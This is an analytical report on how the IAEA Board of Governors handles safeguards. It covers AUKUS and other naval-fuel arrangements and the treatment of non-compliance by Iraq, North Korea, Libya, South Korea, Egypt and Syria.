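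Diverting this fuel would be very difficult for Australia. The suppliers plan to deliver it inside welded reactor units that need no refuelling for about 33 years. Australia would have to cut one open, remove the fuel and recover the uranium chemically, which would disable a costly submarine. It has also promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess fuel. Rauf asks whether a later government could reverse those promises. It could, but building enrichment or reprocessing plants would take time, and the IAEA would be looking for them under Australia's additional protocol.

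Inspectors cannot follow a submarine at sea, so they would have to rely on checks before and after its service and on indirect evidence in between. Rauf proposes that the IAEA verify the amount and composition of the uranium before the supplier closes the reactor, then attach seals that would reveal tampering. During port visits, inspectors could use ultrasound or radiography to check that the reactor was intact. When the submarine retired, they could compare the spent fuel with the original declaration. All this would require access to sensitive naval equipment, which the Australian, American and British navies would all have to accept.

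The partners say that such problems are manageable. In *Nuclear safeguards AUKUS statement to the IAEA Board of Governors* (2024) they assured the Board that the material "will remain subject to IAEA monitoring". This seems to conflict with a clause whose purpose is to suspend safeguards. Rauf asks whether the fuel will then stay under full safeguards, since paragraph 14 by itself guarantees the agency only information about quantity and composition. The assurance and the clause are compatible if Australia accepts more checks than the paragraph requires, but nobody outside the negotiations can judge this until the arrangement is ready.

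### China's campaign in the Board

China has used the Board to contest AUKUS since 2021. It has repeatedly added an agenda item whose title refers to the "transfer of the nuclear materials in the context of AUKUS". The Australian Permanent Mission in Vienna's *IAEA Board of Governors 2026* (2026) lists the item for the March, June and September 2026 meetings. China wants all interested member states to work out how paragraph 14 should apply, instead of leaving it to the Secretariat and the country concerned. Russia has supported the criticism. At the General Conference in September 2026, Russian ambassador Andrei Belousov called the Australian fleet a serious challenge to the system of nuclear control, according to Life.ru's *МИД РФ назвал AUKUS вызовом для системы ядерного нераспространения* (2026).

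The three partners reply that Australia is using the model agreement as its drafters intended. Their latest full answer, delivered to the Board on 10 September 2026, is the UK foreign ministry's *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (FCDO, 2026). They argue that the NPT permits transfers at any level of enrichment if the material is not for weapons and the parties meet the relevant safeguards obligations. They also say that every state has the right to negotiate safeguards with the IAEA directly and in confidence, and that China's item is politically motivated.

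The partners have the better argument on whether the transfer is legal. The NPT forbids the weapon states from handing over nuclear explosives or helping others make them, but it does not prohibit supplying fuel for submarines. Its export rule requires safeguards on material supplied "for peaceful purposes", which does not include naval fuel. Rauf can fairly call this a defect in the treaty, but that does not show that Australia or its suppliers are breaking it.

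China's demand for a wider discussion is harder to dismiss. The first arrangement under paragraph 14 will influence every later one, whatever its parties intend. PINA's *IAEA chief* (2021) reported that the agency's Director General, Rafael Grossi, said in October 2021 that AUKUS could set a precedent. The AUKUS partners first announced that they would set the highest standard for other states, then retreated under criticism. By July 2024, according to Rauf's notes from a side event, the United Kingdom was saying that it did not intend to create a template for anyone else. Rauf proposes an open forum to agree on general principles, while the Secretariat continues confidential talks on each programme. This would protect military secrets and still give other governments a say in how the agency interprets a clause that nearly all of them have accepted.

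China has a clear interest in the outcome. It is one of the five states that don't have to let the IAEA inspect their naval fuel, and Australia wants the submarines largely because of China's growing naval power. China's legal questions may still be valid. The United States and Britain have just as clear an interest, and both would probably examine the clause more suspiciously if China were supplying weapon-grade fuel to a partner of its own.

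So far the campaign has led to more reporting, but not to the collective negotiation China wanted. By November 2025 the Director General had given the Board four reports on Australia's programme, according to the Australian Permanent Mission in Vienna's *Agenda item 10* (2026). China took a draft resolution on AUKUS to the General Conference in September 2022 but withdrew it after failing to win enough support. The EEAS's *EU Statement at the IAEA Board of Governors on Naval Nuclear Propulsion* (2025) welcomed the information Australia had given the agency and treated the talks as a bilateral matter.

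### What the Board will be asked to do

Grossi has promised to send Australia's finished arrangement to the Board for "appropriate action". Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States accept this phrase, while several critics want the Board to give its "approval". The wording could decide whether supporters need a majority to approve the arrangement, or whether the Board only has to take note of it, in which case opponents would need a majority to stop it. The three partners start with one vote each.

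Rauf fears that powerful states will pressure individual governors over AUKUS, as he says they did in an earlier case. No evidence has appeared that they are doing so. There is better evidence of how the United States would like to distinguish between applicants. At a meeting in July 2024, it listed five tests for any naval arrangement, including whether the country had a "strong and consistent track record" of non-proliferation and compliance with safeguards.

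Paragraph 14 contains no such test. Iran told the IAEA in 2018 that it had decided to build naval reactors at some point, and nothing in the text requires it to meet a higher standard than Australia. It would be reasonable to demand more checks from a country that has hidden nuclear work, because the agency has less reason to trust its declarations. But if the Board judges countries' records case by case without agreed criteria, it could treat friends and rivals of the governments that hold the most votes differently, even when their records are similar.

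### Brazil and South Korea

Brazil's nuclear submarine programme is a useful comparison because no weapon state is supplying its fuel. Brazil has been trying to build a submarine for decades, with French help on the vessel but its own low-enriched uranium as fuel. In December 2021, three months after the AUKUS announcement, it told the IAEA that it wanted to discuss "Special Procedures" for submarines and their prototypes (IAEA, *Naval nuclear propulsion*, 2024). Article 13 of its safeguards agreement, to which Argentina and a joint inspection agency are also parties, provides for these procedures in place of paragraph 14.

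Brazil regards naval propulsion as a peaceful use of nuclear energy. On that view, the NPT requires safeguards on the fuel, and inspectors need a way to apply them to a warship. Australia treats propulsion as a military use for which safeguards may be suspended. Both interpretations leave a similar practical problem, because inspectors cannot see the fuel for long periods.

Australia's submarine fuel could be used in a weapon without further enrichment, whereas Brazil's low-enriched uranium could not. But Brazil, unlike Australia, has its own enrichment plants. Rauf expects each Brazilian submarine to need at least three refuellings, so inspectors would have to re-establish what was in the reactor each time. The IAEA inspects Brazil's enrichment plants, though with more restrictions than it accepts in some other countries.

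Brazil's talks with the IAEA have been much less contentious than those on AUKUS. In November 2025, Japan's representative said that Brazil and the IAEA had "accelerated technical discussions" and that inspectors were regularly verifying the design of the facilities (Shimizu, 2025, *Statement by Minister SHIMIZU Chitaru at the IAEA Board of Governors Meeting*). Rauf's account is less reassuring. He reports, without naming his source, that the Secretariat was ready to accept very restrictive procedures proposed by the Brazilian navy until another verification body dissuaded it. If true, this suggests that a Secretariat negotiating in private may concede too much even to a country without great-power backing.

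South Korea became the third applicant in September 2026, when it formally told the Secretariat that it wanted to begin consultations under Article 14 of its agreement, its version of paragraph 14, according to The Korea Times' *IAEA says Korea notifies intent to consult on safeguards arrangement* (2026). The United States has agreed to submarines that use uranium enriched to below 20 per cent, according to The Korea Herald's *IAEA chief welcomes S. Korea's nonproliferation commitment amid nuclear submarine plans* (2026). South Korea hopes to launch the first in the mid-2030s. The Korea Times reported in April that Grossi had said he wanted an "ironclad guarantee" that the project would not lead to proliferation.

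China's ambassador, Li Song, objected at the Board meeting on 18 November 2026, saying that the Board and all member states should decide how to monitor the submarine fuel. He called the project the second transfer of nuclear material for non-peaceful purposes, after AUKUS. But Alaska Native News' *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards* (2026) notes that the two governments have not yet settled who will supply the fuel. The US State Department answered that the IAEA already has the authority to negotiate the arrangement.

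Li's count left out Brazil, which makes its own fuel. The omission could reflect a principle, because a weapon state that supplies naval fuel helps remove material from inspection. But it also singles out the two programmes of American allies in the Pacific. If China objected to Brazil's talks, or if China or Russia offered to supply naval fuel to a partner, that would help show which explanation is right.

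### Where the negotiations stand

Australia formally requested an arrangement in March 2023 and was still negotiating it in September 2026. The talks cover how to define the submarine programme's accounting area and apply safeguards at the new shipyards and other facilities, according to *Agenda item 11* (2026) by the Australian Permanent Mission in Vienna. Inspectors have already visited relevant locations and taken environmental samples. South Korea has only begun consultations. In November the Board discussed the Australian, Brazilian and South Korean programmes under three separate items.

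Australia plans to receive American submarines from the early 2030s and expects its first Australian-built one in the early 2040s. The AUKUS partners' agreement forbids any transfer of nuclear material until Australia has an arrangement with the IAEA, so the Board should have the text of that arrangement before Australia receives the first American submarine.

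## The first referrals: Iraq in 1991 and North Korea in 1993 and 2003

The Board did not find any state in non-compliance until July 1991, 34 years after the agency was founded. It had come closest in 1981, when the Director General reported that inspectors could no longer rule out the diversion of fuel from one reactor in India and another in Pakistan. He stressed that he was not alleging a breach, and within nine months both governments had agreed to extra safeguards. Findlay's study for Harvard's Belfer Center, *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting*, concludes that none of the later non-compliance cases followed the procedure in the Statute.

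Iraq lost its entire nuclear weapons programme within a few years of the Board's finding, while North Korea kept its programme and tested a bomb in 2006. Both countries had comprehensive safeguards agreements, so a difference in legal obligations cannot explain the different outcomes.

### Iraq's clean record

Iraq concluded its safeguards agreement in 1972. During the 1980s inspectors regularly visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad, checked the reactor fuel Iraq had declared and found none missing. The Washington Institute describes Iraq as outwardly in full compliance.

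After Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq secretly worked on enriching uranium, mainly with calutrons, large machines that use magnets to separate the isotope needed for a bomb. It also tried centrifuges and two other methods. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), a report for the US Congress, notes that some of the secret work took place near the sites under inspection.

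The IAEA had no satellite images to help it find sites that Iraq had not declared. The agency's habits may also have hindered it, a possibility Findlay explores in a case study presented in APLN's *The IAEA, Iraq, and the Future of Non-Proliferation*. Inspectors kept their reports short and preferred to let a government correct a problem before they reported it.

Western governments also had reasons not to look closely at Iraq's nuclear work. Iraq was at war with Iran from 1980 to 1988, and the United States, which did not want Iran to win, restored diplomatic relations with Iraq in 1984 and gave it military intelligence. France had supplied Osirak, and West German companies later sold Iraq machinery and know-how for centrifuges. This support helped the weapons programme and probably made the suppliers less curious about it. But there is no sign that any government stopped the Board from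 acting on a report of non-compliance, because the Secretariat never sent it one. Ignorance also explains much of the silence. When the United States and its allies bombed Iraq in 1991, they had strong reasons to find its nuclear sites but still did not know about most of them.

### The Security Council acts before the Board

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and a US-led coalition drove it out early the next year. On 3 April 1991 the Security Council set the ceasefire terms in Resolution 687. The Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes and asked the IAEA's Director General, Hans Blix, to inspect Iraq's nuclear capabilities immediately. Inspectors could go to any site that a new UN Special Commission designated, whether or not Iraq had declared it, a power that had no equivalent in Iraq's safeguards agreement.

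The Council assigned the task to Blix instead of the agency because it hoped to keep the Board out of the case. Iraq was then a Board member, and the United States feared that Iraq and its supporters would disrupt decisions, according to the Belfer Center study.

A chronology in the IAEA's *Iraq's Non-Compliance with Its Safeguards Obligations* (1991) shows how Iraq's secret enrichment programme was exposed. On 18 April Iraq stated that it had nothing to declare, but nine days later it declared some material and facilities. The inspector David Kay later recalled that the first inspection, in May, found so little that the draft report would have cleared Iraq. In June, Iraqi officials kept inspectors out of two sites and removed equipment, but photographs of the equipment strengthened the suspicion of secret enrichment. According to a United Nations record, the United States told the Security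 Council that month that it had indisputable evidence of a weapons effort. Iraq admitted to the enrichment programme on 7 July.

The Board met on 18 July to consider a resolution that the five permanent members of the Security Council had drafted together. The Board found Iraq in non-compliance by 31 votes to 1, with Iraq voting against and Cuba, Nigeria and Tunisia abstaining. It then reported the violation to the Security Council, which more than three months earlier had ordered the inspections that uncovered it.

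Enforcement against Iraq therefore began with its military defeat, before the Board made its finding. According to the IAEA record of the debate, Canada's governor told the Board in September 1991 that Iraq's defeat had made it possible to gather enough authority to act, and warned that "such a situation might not prevail" in future cases. The finding still had some legal use. The Soviet governor said that the Council had relied on it in August, when it declared in Resolution 707 that Iraq had violated the NPT.

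The evidence against Iraq would have justified the same finding without a war. France's governor listed about 100 tonnes of hidden natural uranium and 500 grams of a uranium compound enriched to an average of 4 per cent. Inspectors later found that Iraq had produced three grams of plutonium using a reactor under safeguards. Iraq called this amount insignificant. Germany's governor replied that the agency might well have exempted the plutonium if Iraq had reported it.

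Iraq had a better argument about consistency. Its governor pointed out that nobody on the Board had questioned the American bombing of Iraqi nuclear facilities. He also said that governors had just rejected a draft resolution on South Africa because it mentioned special inspections. Both were fair reasons to question the Board's impartiality, but they did not rebut the charge that Iraq had hidden an enrichment programme.

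### Pressure over when to close the Iraqi file

Inspectors destroyed or removed what remained of the programme over the next few years. The permanent members then disagreed about when to declare the work finished. In 1997 the Secretariat prepared a long report on what it had learned since 1991. The United States and the United Kingdom feared that it would sound too favourable to Iraq and sent their ambassadors to advise Blix to leave conclusions to the Security Council. Robert Einhorn, a US official, made several trips to Vienna to contest every issue that the head of the IAEA's Iraq team wanted to close. France, Russia and China, by contrast, asked the agency to stop investigating the past and only monitor. The Secretariat refused both demands, according to the Belfer Center study, which draws on a history of the inspections by Gudrun Harrer.

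In March 2003 Blix's successor, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. The inspectors had resisted pressure to change their conclusions, but they could not make the United States and the United Kingdom, both permanent members of the Council, act on them. The two countries invaded later that month without new Council authorisation. Their own investigators afterwards found no revived programme either.

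### North Korea's plutonium

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985, reportedly because the Soviet Union had made this a condition for supplying reactors. It should have had a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force within 18 months but took until April 1992, so the Board had no such agreement to enforce before then.

North Korea's first declaration, in May 1992, listed a small reactor at the Yongbyon nuclear centre and a "Radiochemical Laboratory", which was really a plant for separating plutonium from used reactor fuel. The country showed inspectors less than 100 grams of plutonium and said this was all it had separated at the plant, in a single operation in 1990.

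The inspectors tested this claim by comparing the plutonium with the waste. Separation divides dissolved fuel into plutonium and radioactive waste. The mix of isotopes in each depends on how long the fuel spent in the reactor and how long ago the plant processed it, so plutonium and waste from the same operation should match. North Korea's did not, which indicated that there was both plutonium and waste that the inspectors had not seen. In a briefing to the Security Council, published by the IAEA (1993), Blix compared the two samples to gloves from different pairs.

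The analysis indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium several times, but it did not show whether the undeclared amount was a few grams or the several kilograms needed for a bomb. Finding the missing waste could settle this. A few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but Blix estimated that separating each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste, which is much harder to hide.

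### Satellite pictures and a special inspection

Blix had said in 1991 that inspectors succeeded in Iraq largely because governments told them where to look, and had asked for satellite information. The United States now provided pictures of two places at Yongbyon that looked like waste stores. IAEA officials had visited one of them in September 1992 and had seen a one-storey building with military equipment inside. Pictures taken during its construction showed a lower floor, which landscaping had since hidden. At the other site, North Korea had covered an apparent waste store with earth, removed the road and planted trees. Its layout resembled that of the waste site at Tuwaitha in Iraq, which inspectors already knew.

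After North Korea refused informal visits to the two sites, Blix formally requested a special inspection on 9 February 1993. The IAEA had never demanded a special inspection of an undeclared site. Comprehensive agreements allow special inspections when the agency considers the information from a state, including what routine inspections reveal, inadequate to do its job. During a special inspection, inspectors can go beyond the places that routine inspections cover. The state and the agency must first consult about access, but if they disagree, the Board can order urgent steps.

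The Board took up the request at its meeting of 22–25 February. Secretariat experts explained the mismatched samples in a closed session and showed the governors the satellite pictures. Fischer (1997), in *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*, an excerpt from his history of the agency, calls this a useful precedent for access to national intelligence. The Board then declared, without a vote, that access to the two sites was essential and urgent, and asked Blix to report back within a month.

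North Korea argued that the sites were military and that the agency was relying on information from a third party. It later accused Secretariat officials of joining a hostile country's plot. The complaint about intelligence had some merit, because few countries had such satellites and the United States could choose whose secrets to reveal. Russia later raised similar objections to the use of intelligence in safeguards. But the inspectors' suspicion that something was missing came from their own samples, in which they had found discrepancies by July 1992, before they became interested in the satellite pictures. They learned from American intelligence where the missing waste might be.

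### The finding of April 1993

On 12 March 1993 North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT. The treaty requires three months' notice, so North Korea's safeguards agreement remained in force during that period. Blix warned that he would have to report non-compliance if the country did not admit inspectors by the end of the month, but it still refused.

The Board made its finding on 1 April and referred North Korea to the Security Council. Whitaker (1993) reported that day in *Pressure on Pyongyang increases* that China and Libya had voted against the resolution and that India, Pakistan, Syria and Vietnam had abstained. At most 29 of the 35 members therefore voted for it. China had let two earlier resolutions calling for access pass without a vote, and opposed only the one that referred the case to the Security Council.

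The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) explains the resolution, in which the Board found that North Korea had denied access that its agreement required, and that the agency could not verify that there had been no diversion. The Board did not accuse North Korea of diverting plutonium to weapons. Both findings were sound even if only a few grams of plutonium were missing, because North Korea had refused access in writing.

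### How a bargain postponed the inspection

The Security Council responded on 11 May by asking North Korea to meet its obligations. Thirteen members voted for the resolution, and China and Pakistan abstained. It did not mention sanctions, which China opposed and could have vetoed. The Independent reported that South Korea, the country most directly threatened, did not want sanctions yet either. Its capital lay within range of North Korean artillery, and the North was threatening to treat sanctions as a declaration of war.

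The United States then negotiated with North Korea directly. In June 1993, the United States persuaded North Korea to suspend its withdrawal from the NPT, one day before the withdrawal was due to take effect, and to accept normal inspections at its declared sites. The two suspected waste stores stayed closed to inspectors. In May 1994, North Korea unloaded the Yongbyon reactor so hastily that inspectors could no longer reconstruct the fuel's history, which might have shown how much plutonium the country had made.

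The Board suspended technical assistance on 10 June 1994, and three days later North Korea gave notice that it was leaving the IAEA. The United States proposed phased sanctions, and North Korea repeated that they would mean war. Former US president Jimmy Carter then travelled to Pyongyang and returned with an offer from North Korea's leader, Kim Il Sung, that reopened negotiations.

The United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework in October 1994. North Korea promised to freeze its reactors and separation plant under IAEA monitoring and eventually dismantle them. In return, the United States would organise the supply of two modern power reactors, worth about $4 billion and paid for mostly by South Korea. North Korea was also to receive 500,000 tons of heavy oil a year and, in time, full diplomatic relations (Dorn and Fulton, 1997, *Securing Compliance with Disarmament Treaties*).

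Under the freeze deal, North Korea would have to comply fully with its safeguards agreement only when a significant part of the reactor project was complete, just before the delivery of key nuclear components. Fischer estimated that inspectors would have to wait at least five years to enter the two sites, although the Board had called that access essential and urgent in February 1993. In November 1994, at the Security Council's request, the Board authorised the Director General to monitor the freeze.

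Critics in the United States complained that North Korea was being paid to stop doing what it had already promised not to do. Fischer defends the bargain on the grounds that the United States could live with uncertainty about how much plutonium North Korea had already separated, but not with further production. One of the unfinished reactors could have made enough for five to ten warheads a year. This was a reasonable judgement, and critics had no convincing alternative. But the bargain set aside the question of past production, which the IAEA had been trying to answer, and the agency had no part in negotiating the terms.

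### The second referral and three years of waiting

The Agreed Framework broke down in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of running a secret uranium enrichment programme. In December North Korea cut the IAEA's seals, disabled its cameras and expelled its inspectors. On 10 January 2003 it announced that its withdrawal from the NPT would take effect the next day.

The Board found North Korea in further non-compliance on 12 February 2003 and referred it to the Security Council again, by 31 votes to none. Cuba and Russia abstained, according to the Acronym Institute's *IAEA Resolution on North Korea, February 12* (2003). China, which had voted against the first referral, did not oppose this one. ElBaradei told the Board that the country had been in "chronic non-compliance" since 1993.

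Russia called the referral premature and said it would have supported the resolution if the United States and North Korea had opened direct talks. Its vote thus depended on American diplomacy rather than on whether North Korea had broken its agreement. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Alexander Losyukov, also said in an interview that North Korea had no nuclear weapons programme, a claim that proved wrong.

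The Security Council discussed the case in April 2003 but took no action. From August, China hosted talks with the United States, Russia, Japan and the two Koreas, and the main powers preferred to handle the matter there. North Korea declared in February 2005 that it had nuclear weapons, and the Council still did nothing. It passed its first resolution since the referral in July 2006, after North Korea tested missiles. On 14 October 2006, five days after the first North Korean nuclear test, it imposed broad sanctions, with China voting in favour. The test had made North Korea's weapons impossible to ignore, although the Board had not sent the Council a new finding in the meantime.

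The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2006) argued that governments had improved the IAEA's ability to detect violations but had failed to strengthen its authority to act once it found one.

### Technical evidence or great-power politics?

The case for the Board is that both countries had broken their comprehensive safeguards agreements and that it acted on what inspectors had found. This is convincing as far as the findings go, because Iraq had admitted to its enrichment programme and North Korea was openly refusing access. Support also went well beyond America's allies. Iran, Egypt and Malaysia were on the Board in February 2003, and none voted against referring North Korea.

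The Belfer Center study treats the falling number of votes for non-compliance findings as a sign of growing politicisation. It compares the findings against Iraq in 1991, North Korea in 1993, Iran in 2005 and Syria in 2011, but omits the 2003 finding against North Korea, which won as many votes as the one against Iraq and met no opposition. Russia's and China's changing positions on North Korea suggest that governments weighed the likely consequences of a referral as well as the evidence.

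Those consequences depended much more on power than on the evidence. Iraq had just lost a war, and no permanent member was willing to protect it, so inspectors could search sites across the country. North Korea could threaten Seoul, and China could veto sanctions. North Korea kept inspectors out of two suspected waste stores for more than a decade, even though the Board twice found it in non-compliance.

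## Similar violations, different outcomes: Libya, South Korea, Egypt and Syria

In addition to more extensive breaches by Iran, the Board dealt with undeclared nuclear work in Libya, South Korea, Egypt and Syria between 2003 and 2011. All four had comprehensive safeguards agreements and had failed to report what those agreements required. Their legal obligations were the same, so the different outcomes must come from what the four states did or from what other governments wanted. Romania's earlier case shows how the Board treated a small breach before the Iranian dispute began.

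| State and year of decision | Undeclared work | How it came to light | Board's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romania, 1992 | About 0.1 grams of plutonium | A new government reported it | Non-compliance; Security Council informed |
| Libya, 2004 | Centrifuges, uranium gas, weapon documents | Libya announced it after talks with the US and UK | Non-compliance; Security Council informed |
| South Korea, 2004 | About 0.2 grams of enriched uranium, less than a gram of plutonium, about 150 kilograms of natural uranium metal | South Korea reported most of it | Chair's statement of "serious concern" |
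| Egypt, 2005 | Kilograms of uranium and thorium, research experiments | IAEA staff read Egyptian scientific papers | Chair's summary, no finding |
| Syria, 2011 | A reactor | Israel bombed it and the US supplied intelligence | Non-compliance and referral |

### Romania reports its old government

In April 1992 Romania told the IAEA that a research institute at Pitești had secretly separated about 100 milligrams of plutonium in 1985, under the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu. Romania asked for a special inspection, which confirmed the account in May. Blix then reported non-compliance to the Board. According to Findlay, Blix acknowledged that safeguards were not designed to catch such tiny quantities but said this did not excuse states from observing their agreements.

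The Board did not pass a resolution. Its Chair said Romania had corrected the breach, and asked Blix to report it to the Security Council "for information purposes", a category that does not appear in the Statute. Nobody had a reason to object, since Ceaușescu was dead and the new government, ElBaradei later wrote, had wanted the inspection to discredit Ceaușescu further.

### Libya trades its programme for better relations

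Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, announced on 19 December 2003 that he would give up the country's weapons of mass destruction. Libya had imported more than 1.5 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich, and had ordered 10,000 centrifuges. Its supplier, a smuggling network run by the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan, also provided nuclear weapon designs. Libya had not yet enriched uranium on any scale.

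The announcement followed months of secret talks with the United States and the United Kingdom. American and British experts had already visited more than ten sites without telling the IAEA, and the two governments planned to remove the most sensitive equipment themselves. Libya insisted on involving the agency. When ElBaradei heard that American and British officials were about to fly to Tripoli, he threatened to tell the Board that their interference was preventing him from doing his job. In January 2004 John Bolton, a senior US official, agreed that IAEA inspectors would measure and sample everything before it left the country.

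On 10 March 2004 the Board found Libya in non-compliance, commended it for correcting the breach, and reported the case to the Security Council "for information purposes only". Libya had wanted an assurance that no Council member would use the report to justify an attack, as it had seen happen to Iraq a year earlier. Other governments hoped that treating Libya gently would encourage Iran to cooperate. The Council's president welcomed Libya's decision, and the United States began lifting sanctions the following month.

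The two Western powers negotiated the deal and nearly left the IAEA out of it. But Libya did what the deal required and gave inspectors access beyond its legal obligations. In September 2008 the Board agreed that the issues were no longer outstanding.

### South Korea avoids a finding

In August 2004, South Korea told the IAEA that government scientists had used lasers to enrich uranium in 2000. They made about 200 milligrams, enriched to roughly 10 per cent on average and up to 77 per cent. This amount is less than a hundred-thousandth of what the agency considers enough for a weapon. Inspectors also learned of a chemical enrichment experiment in 1979–81, the separation of less than a gram of plutonium in the early 1980s, and the undeclared production of about 150 kilograms of natural uranium metal in the 1980s. South Korea said its scientists had acted without the government's knowledge.

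South Korea confessed as it was preparing its first declaration under the additional protocol, which would have made the work harder to hide. In 1999 it had denied the plutonium experiments, and in 2002 and 2003 it had refused to let inspectors visit the laser laboratory. Once the investigation began, however, it cooperated actively.

ElBaradei reported the failures as "a matter of serious concern" without calling them non-compliance. In November 2004 the Board's Chair, Ingrid Hall of Canada, repeated his phrase in a summary. She noted that the quantities were not significant and that the experiments seemed to have stopped. The Board passed no resolution and sent nothing to the Security Council.

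South Korea had lobbied hard in Washington against a referral, which it feared would put it in the same class as North Korea and Iran. US officials were divided. Bolton suggested that reporting South Korea could help show the country was not seeking weapons, though some suspected he wanted a precedent to use against Iran. At the Board meeting, the US ambassador argued that the breach was not worth reporting. ElBaradei pointed out that the United States had been demanding automatic referral for Iran.

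Two other accounts allege stronger pressure. Global Issues' *The Week the IAEA Applied a Nuclear Double Standard* (2009), citing the Washington Post, alleges that South Korean officials threatened ElBaradei's re-election to keep the enrichment out of his report, but his report described it in detail. Rauf, who worked in ElBaradei's office at the time, writes that pressure blocked a draft non-compliance resolution on a "nuclear-dependent State". He does not name the country, but the description would fit South Korea, which relies on American nuclear protection.

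### Egypt follows the South Korean precedent

IAEA staff found the Egyptian case themselves, through scientific papers that described materials and experiments Egypt had never declared. In October 2004 inspectors went to the Inshas research centre near Cairo. According to *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*, Egypt had failed to declare 67 kilograms of imported uranium tetrafluoride, 3 kilograms of uranium metal, 9.5 kilograms of thorium compounds, and fuel rods enriched to 10 per cent. It had also irradiated uranium and thorium and dissolved them in undeclared laboratories, a first step towards separating weapons material. Some of the undeclared activities were up to 40 years old, but the irradiation experiments took place between 1990 and 2003.

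Egypt said that it had not understood its duty to report small quantities of nuclear material used in research. ElBaradei, an Egyptian, blamed neglect and found no evidence of a weapons programme. His report of February 2005 called the repeated failures "a matter of concern", omitting the word "serious" that he had used for South Korea. The Board endorsed the report in a Chair's summary without passing a resolution.

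Olli Heinonen, a senior safeguards official who worked on the case, recalls that ElBaradei was keen to pursue it because he was seeking re-election and Egypt had not supported his candidacy. This account counts against the obvious suspicion that ElBaradei, an Egyptian, favoured his own country. He was also firm in a later dispute. When inspectors found particles of highly enriched uranium at Inshas in 2007 and 2008, Egypt accused the agency of incompetence or bad faith. ElBaradei threatened to give the Board a full account of the disorder his staff had found there, and Egypt backed down within days.

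In its statement for 2008, the agency declared the original questions settled, although it had not identified the source of the particles. Egypt suggested that they came from contaminated transport containers. In 2010, after leaving the IAEA, Heinonen still considered this matter unresolved.

### Syria's bombed reactor

Israel destroyed a building at Dair Alzour in eastern Syria in September 2007. The United States waited until April 2008 to give the IAEA evidence that it had been a reactor. By the time inspectors visited in June, Syria had cleared the ruins and put up a new building. The inspectors found particles of chemically processed uranium, which Syria said had come from Israeli bombs. Syria claimed the site had been a missile plant and refused to let the inspectors return, and Israel would not share its evidence.

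Western governments did not press the case at first. ElBaradei complained about their silence on the Israeli attack and suspected that they hoped to draw Syria away from Iran. But he resisted their later calls for a special inspection, saying there was no obvious legal basis for one. Findlay reasonably calls this odd, since the agency had demanded one in North Korea on similar grounds.

His successor, Yukiya Amano, reported in May 2011 that the building was "very likely a nuclear reactor". On 9 June the Board found Syria in non-compliance for failing to declare it and referred the case to the Security Council. Only 17 of the 35 members voted in favour, including the United States, its European allies and South Korea, a co-sponsor of the resolution. China, Russia, Pakistan, Azerbaijan, Ecuador and Venezuela voted against. Eleven abstained, including India, Brazil, South Africa and Jordan,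 and Mongolia was absent.

Russia argued that a reactor that no longer existed could not threaten peace. Others worried about the evidence, since the Board had acted on the agency's "best assessment" without definite proof. Bruno Pellaud, a former head of safeguards, favoured requesting a special inspection first, because a refusal would have strengthened the referral. *IAEA Verification Activities* (2020), by the Russian diplomats Maslov and Ustinov, argues critically that the conclusions on Syria rested mostly on information from third parties. The Security Council took no action. In 2014 Russia tried to remove Syria from the Board's agenda but lost the vote.

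### What inspectors found after Assad fell

Syria began to cooperate with inspectors shortly before rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. By September of that year it had let them take samples at two of three places linked to the reactor, according to the IAEA (2024). The new president, Ahmad al-Sharaa, then promised unrestricted access. The Arms Control Association (2025) reported that samples from one location contained many particles of processed natural uranium.

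The decisive evidence came from Syria itself. *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA* (Davenport, 2026) reports that the government wrote to the agency on 17 July 2026 about a newly discovered store, which Grossi visited in August. Inspectors confirmed about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal there. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that 55 tonnes were fuel rods and the rest scrap and waste, and that the agency had also identified the plant that made the fuel. Excavation at the bombed site uncovered cooling equipment consistent with a reactor. Grossi said the reactor was of a type that could quickly produce material for weapons (Murphy, 2026).

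On 9 September 2026 the Board declared that Syria was no longer in non-compliance. Egypt, Jordan, Morocco and Saudi Arabia proposed the resolution and no member objected, according to *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities* (Murphy, 2026). The uranium will stay in Syria under IAEA supervision. La Nación's *UN nuclear watchdog board wraps up probe* reports that the draft ended the 2011 demands but asked Grossi to keep reporting on the remaining work. Britain's representative asked for more information on where the material came from and urged Syria to adopt an additional protocol (Farrey, 2026, *Syria*).

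These discoveries show that the 2011 finding was correct, even though much of the evidence for it came from governments hostile to Syria. They also weaken Russia's argument that nothing remained to worry about, since tonnes of reactor fuel were still hidden in the country. But Syria admitted the truth after a change of government, and there is little sign that the Board's finding led to the admission.

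### Should every serious breach go to the Security Council?

The best-known critic of the Board's decisions is Pierre Goldschmidt (not the French governor Bertrand Goldschmidt), who headed the safeguards department during the Libyan, South Korean and Egyptian investigations. In *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*, he argues that South Korea and Egypt were plainly in non-compliance. The Board must report any non-compliance it finds, so its silence could imply that secret enrichment does not count as non-compliance. Iran used the confusion to argue that its own referral was illegal because inspectors had never written the word "non-compliance", although they had not used it about Libya either.

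Goldschmidt accepts that there was no sign of military involvement in South Korea or Egypt, but he rejects the excuses made for Egypt. If publishing an experiment made it harmless, a state could defend any secret work by pointing to an article about it. The age of some experiments matters little when others continued until 2003. Small quantities are no excuse either, since the Board did not treat Iran's use of 1.6 kilograms of uranium gas to test centrifuges as trivial.

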